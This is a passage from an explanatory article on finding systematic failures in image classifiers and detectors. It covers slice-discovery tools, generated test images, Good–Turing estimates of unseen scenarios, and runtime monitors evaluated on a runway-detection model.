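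These results measure how often Domino finds a known group, not how often the groups it finds are real. The program returns several groups, and the evaluation counts only the one that best matches the known group, so the rest could be meaningless. Even the best match often includes images from outside the known group. In tests on photographs with simulated model errors, an average of 57% of the ten images that Domino placed most firmly in the best match belonged to the known group. A tester should therefore treat each group as unconfirmed. Eyuboglu and colleagues also warn that a tool like theirs could give people a false sense of security about the groups it misses.

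In tests on photographs with trained models, CLIP's embeddings worked nearly 15 percentage points better than the tested model's own internal representation. A likely reason, according to *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026), is that training encourages a network to ignore variations that don't matter for its task, so its representation may hold little trace of a variation that still causes errors. The difference was much smaller when the model relied on a misleading clue such as a chest drain, presumably because a model has to represent a clue to use it.

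No embedding can make up for images missing from the test set. *FailureAtlas* (2025), which studies text-to-image models, points out that methods relying on embeddings are still limited by the test set they are given.

### Searching along chosen dimensions

Testers can get around this limit by generating the missing images. *Identification of Systematic Errors of Image Classifiers on Rare Subgroups* (Metzen, Hutmacher and colleagues, 2023) does this with a method called PromptAttack. Experts first choose relevant dimensions, such as colour, weather and background, and list the values of each. Combinatorial testing then selects a manageable number of combinations. PromptAttack turns each combination into a prompt, such as "a photo of an orange minivan in snow", and a text-to-image model generates a set of pictures from it. PromptAttack then runs the classifier on the pictures and ranks the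 combinations by the median probability that the classifier assigns to the correct class.

The researchers found conditions in which one classifier often mistook minivans for snowploughs, while two others mistook them for pickup trucks and police vans under different conditions. A collection of real photographs might contain no examples of these combinations.

Metzen and colleagues want to find errors that a better classifier could avoid. In theory, they subtract the errors that even an ideal classifier would make, such as when fog hides the whole car. They can't calculate those errors for generated images, so they choose conditions in which the correct class should remain clear. Some images may still show the wrong object or leave out the requested condition. Using the median score across images keeps a few bad ones from determining the result, but it can also hide real failures. If a classifier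 is confident and correct on 60 of 100 images and fails on the other 40, its median score is still high.

*Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions* (Gannamaneni, Rao and colleagues, 2025) also starts from chosen dimensions but uses real images. For a pedestrian detector, the dimensions might include age, clothing colour and how much of the person is hidden. Few data sets record these details, so CLIP labels each pedestrian. The search program SliceLine then looks for combinations of labels with high error rates, taking into account how many pedestrians each combination covers.

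CLIP's labels are sometimes wrong, which can hide a weak group. Suppose a detector misses 40% of people in dark clothes and 10% of everyone else. Suppose also that CLIP is right about 70% of the people it labels as wearing dark clothes and 90% of the people it labels as not wearing them. The detector then misses 31% of the first labelled group and 13% of the second, so the measured gap is 18 percentage points when the true gap is 30.

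Gannamaneni and colleagues correct for this. Let p be the share of "dark" labels that are right and q the share of "not dark" labels that are right. If $e_C$ and $e_{\neg C}$ are the error rates for the two labels, the true error rate for people in dark clothes is

$$e_S = \frac{q\,e_C - (1-p)\,e_{\neg C}}{p+q-1} .$$

In the example, this gives (0.9 × 0.31 − 0.3 × 0.13) / 0.6 = 40%, which is correct. Someone has to check a sample of the labels by hand to find p and q.

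The formula assumes that CLIP's mistakes are unrelated to the detector's. This is doubtful for people who are far away or partly hidden, since both programs may make mistakes on the same people. The researchers' own experiments showed that the assumption doesn't always hold.

### Starting from conditions or from errors

PromptAttack and the method of Gannamaneni and colleagues start from conditions and look for errors, while Domino starts from errors and looks for a condition that explains them.

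When engineers start from conditions, they already know what each group means, so they know which images to collect if the model does badly on one. They also get a score for the conditions in which the model does well, which a list of weak groups alone doesn't provide. They need that score to argue that a system is safe.

However, the search can't find a dimension nobody chose. *VISLIX* (2025) makes this criticism of a tool that sorts images by predefined objects. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) similarly notes that clinically important failures don't always match the information developers have about their images. The racing-car team, for example, noticed the trouble with orange cones by examining errors.

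It makes sense to start from conditions and then use the remaining errors to look for gaps in the list. Suppose Domino finds 40 images on which a detector often fails and describes them as "bridge". The tester can write a condition that doesn't mention errors, such as "the road passes under a bridge", and collect 200 new images that satisfy it. If the detector does badly on these too, the scenario belongs on the list. If it does well, the original failures may have been a coincidence, or something else in those images may have caused them, such as a sharp shadow across the road.

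### Estimating what is still missing

None of these methods can show that a list is complete. A statistical method can estimate how often unlisted situations will occur, although it can't identify them. It is called the Good–Turing estimate, after the mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing. The tester observes n situations in real use, sorts them into kinds, and counts the kinds that occurred exactly once. If there are $N_1$ of these, the estimated chance that the next situation is of a new kind is

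$$\hat{p}_{\text{new}} = \frac{N_1}{n} .$$

If 12 of 1,000 observed situations are of a kind seen only once, the chance is about 12 / 1,000, or 1.2%.

To see why this works, suppose we set aside one of the 1,000 situations at random. Its kind would be missing from the other 999 only if it were one of the 12 whose kind occurs once, and the chance of that is exactly 1.2%. If all the situations come from the same source and their order doesn't matter, the next situation should be about as likely to be of a new kind as the one set aside.

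The estimate is less reassuring for a large fleet. If its cars encounter 10,000 situations a day, about 120 of those situations will be of kinds missing from the sample, and the estimate doesn't show whether any are dangerous. It is also imprecise, because another sample of 1,000 could easily have contained 7 or 18 kinds that appeared only once, instead of 12.

The estimate depends on how finely the tester sorts the situations. If every image with a different arrangement of cars counts as a new kind, nearly all kinds will occur once and the estimate will be close to 100%. If the only kinds are "day" and "night", the estimate will probably be zero. A useful division separates situations that could affect the model differently, which is hard to do before knowing what affects it. The tester also has to notice when a situation is unusual, because wildfire smoke filed under "fog" won't be counted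 as new.

The situations must also be independent. If a camera takes ten images a second, a carnival procession that passes for a minute appears in 600 images, so it doesn't count as a kind seen once, even though the car has met only one procession. Counting separate encounters, or taking one image from each trip, is better.

The estimate applies only to the conditions in which the sample was collected. A sample from Singapore cannot be used to estimate how often a car will meet something new in a Norwegian winter. New kinds of scenario can also appear in the same city, for example when electric scooters go on sale there. The tester therefore needs a new sample whenever the place, season or users change, and from time to time even if they seem the same.

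Unlisted scenarios are central to ISO 21448, a standard on the hazards road vehicles can pose even when nothing in them has broken. It distinguishes known hazardous scenarios from unknown ones, and manufacturers are expected to reduce the risk from both. Sahu and Carlan criticise the standard for requiring data that approximate the real world without practical guidance on collecting them. A Good–Turing estimate of how often unknown scenarios occur could support part of a manufacturer's safety argument, but the manufacturer would still need separate evidence about how the car behaves in them.

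### Checking inputs while the system runs

Since some unlisted situations will occur, a system can try to recognise them in use. There are two different problems to detect. An input may lie outside every listed scenario, or it may lie inside a listed scenario and the model may still get it wrong. If $s_1, \dots, s_k$ are the listed scenarios and c(x) = 0 again marks a wrong output, these are

$$x \notin D^{s_1} \cup \dots \cup D^{s_k} \qquad \text{and} \qquad x \in D^{s_i},\; c(x) = 0 .$$

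Suppose a car's detector was tested in rain but not in wildfire smoke. If it misses a cyclist in rain, the engineers already have a rough idea from the rain score of how often this happens, and they have to improve the detector or restrict its use. They have no score that applies to smoke, even if the detector happens to find every cyclist in it. They need to decide whether smoke belongs in the operational design domain (ODD) and, if it does, test the detector in smoke.

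*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* tests three kinds of monitor on a model that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. Each monitor can reject an image or the model's answer to it:

- The ODD monitor checks whether the aircraft's position and angle are within the permitted ranges, such as a distance of 0.08 to 3 nautical miles and a roll of no more than 10 degrees either way.
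- The out-of-distribution monitor looks for unfamiliar images. It measures brightness, saturation, visual complexity and the number of edges, and rejects an image if any of these is extreme compared with the training images.
- The out-of-model-scope monitor looks for unusual behaviour by the model. It compares values from just before the model's output with those that accompanied correct answers in training.

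The test used 2,212 synthetic images of 79 runways that the model had not seen. The model made an error on 20.2% of the images. All figures in the table are percentages, and the first two columns are shares of all images. The last column, calculated from the paper's results, gives the error rate on the images that the monitor did not reject.

| Monitor | Errors caught | Correct answers rejected | Error rate on accepted images |
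|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 20.2 |
| ODD | 4.6 | 15.9 | 19.6 |
| Out-of-distribution | 4.1 | 15.0 | 19.9 |
| Out-of-model-scope | 4.0 | 6.6 | 18.1 |
| All three | 9.7 | 31.1 | 17.7 |

Together the monitors caught about half of the errors, and the paper concludes that they complement one another. It also acknowledges that they reject too many correct answers for safety-critical use. The last column suggests a more serious problem, which is that the three monitors together caught only slightly more errors than random rejection would have. They rejected 40.8% of the images and caught errors on 9.7% of all images, while rejecting the same number at random would have caught errors on about 8.2%. Used alone, the ODD and out-of-distribution monitors did little better than chance at catching errors.

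The ODD monitor is still useful because it is meant to keep the model from running where engineers never intended it to. A correct answer on an input outside the permitted range may just be luck. But a designer can't assume that an image is safe because it has passed all three monitors.

The out-of-distribution monitor was much more effective on some altered images. In the heaviest artificial fog, the model made errors on 29.3% of images, and the monitor caught nearly all of them. But it also rejected most of the correct answers, leaving only about 5% of the images for the model to use. Medium frosted blur raised the model's error rate to 38.6%, but the monitor caught errors on only 6% of images. This blur apparently changes the four measured properties too little to trigger the monitor.

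The ODD monitor could not detect any of these changes, because a monitor can enforce a limit only if the system can measure it. The ODD required clear daylight and good weather, but the data set recorded only position, angle, place and approximate time of day, so the monitor had no information about fog.

Engineers can save the rejected inputs and look through them for scenarios to add to the list. But a new Good–Turing estimate needs a random sample of everything the system encounters, including the inputs it accepts. The rejected inputs alone are not such a sample, because the monitors select unusual images and miss some new situations.
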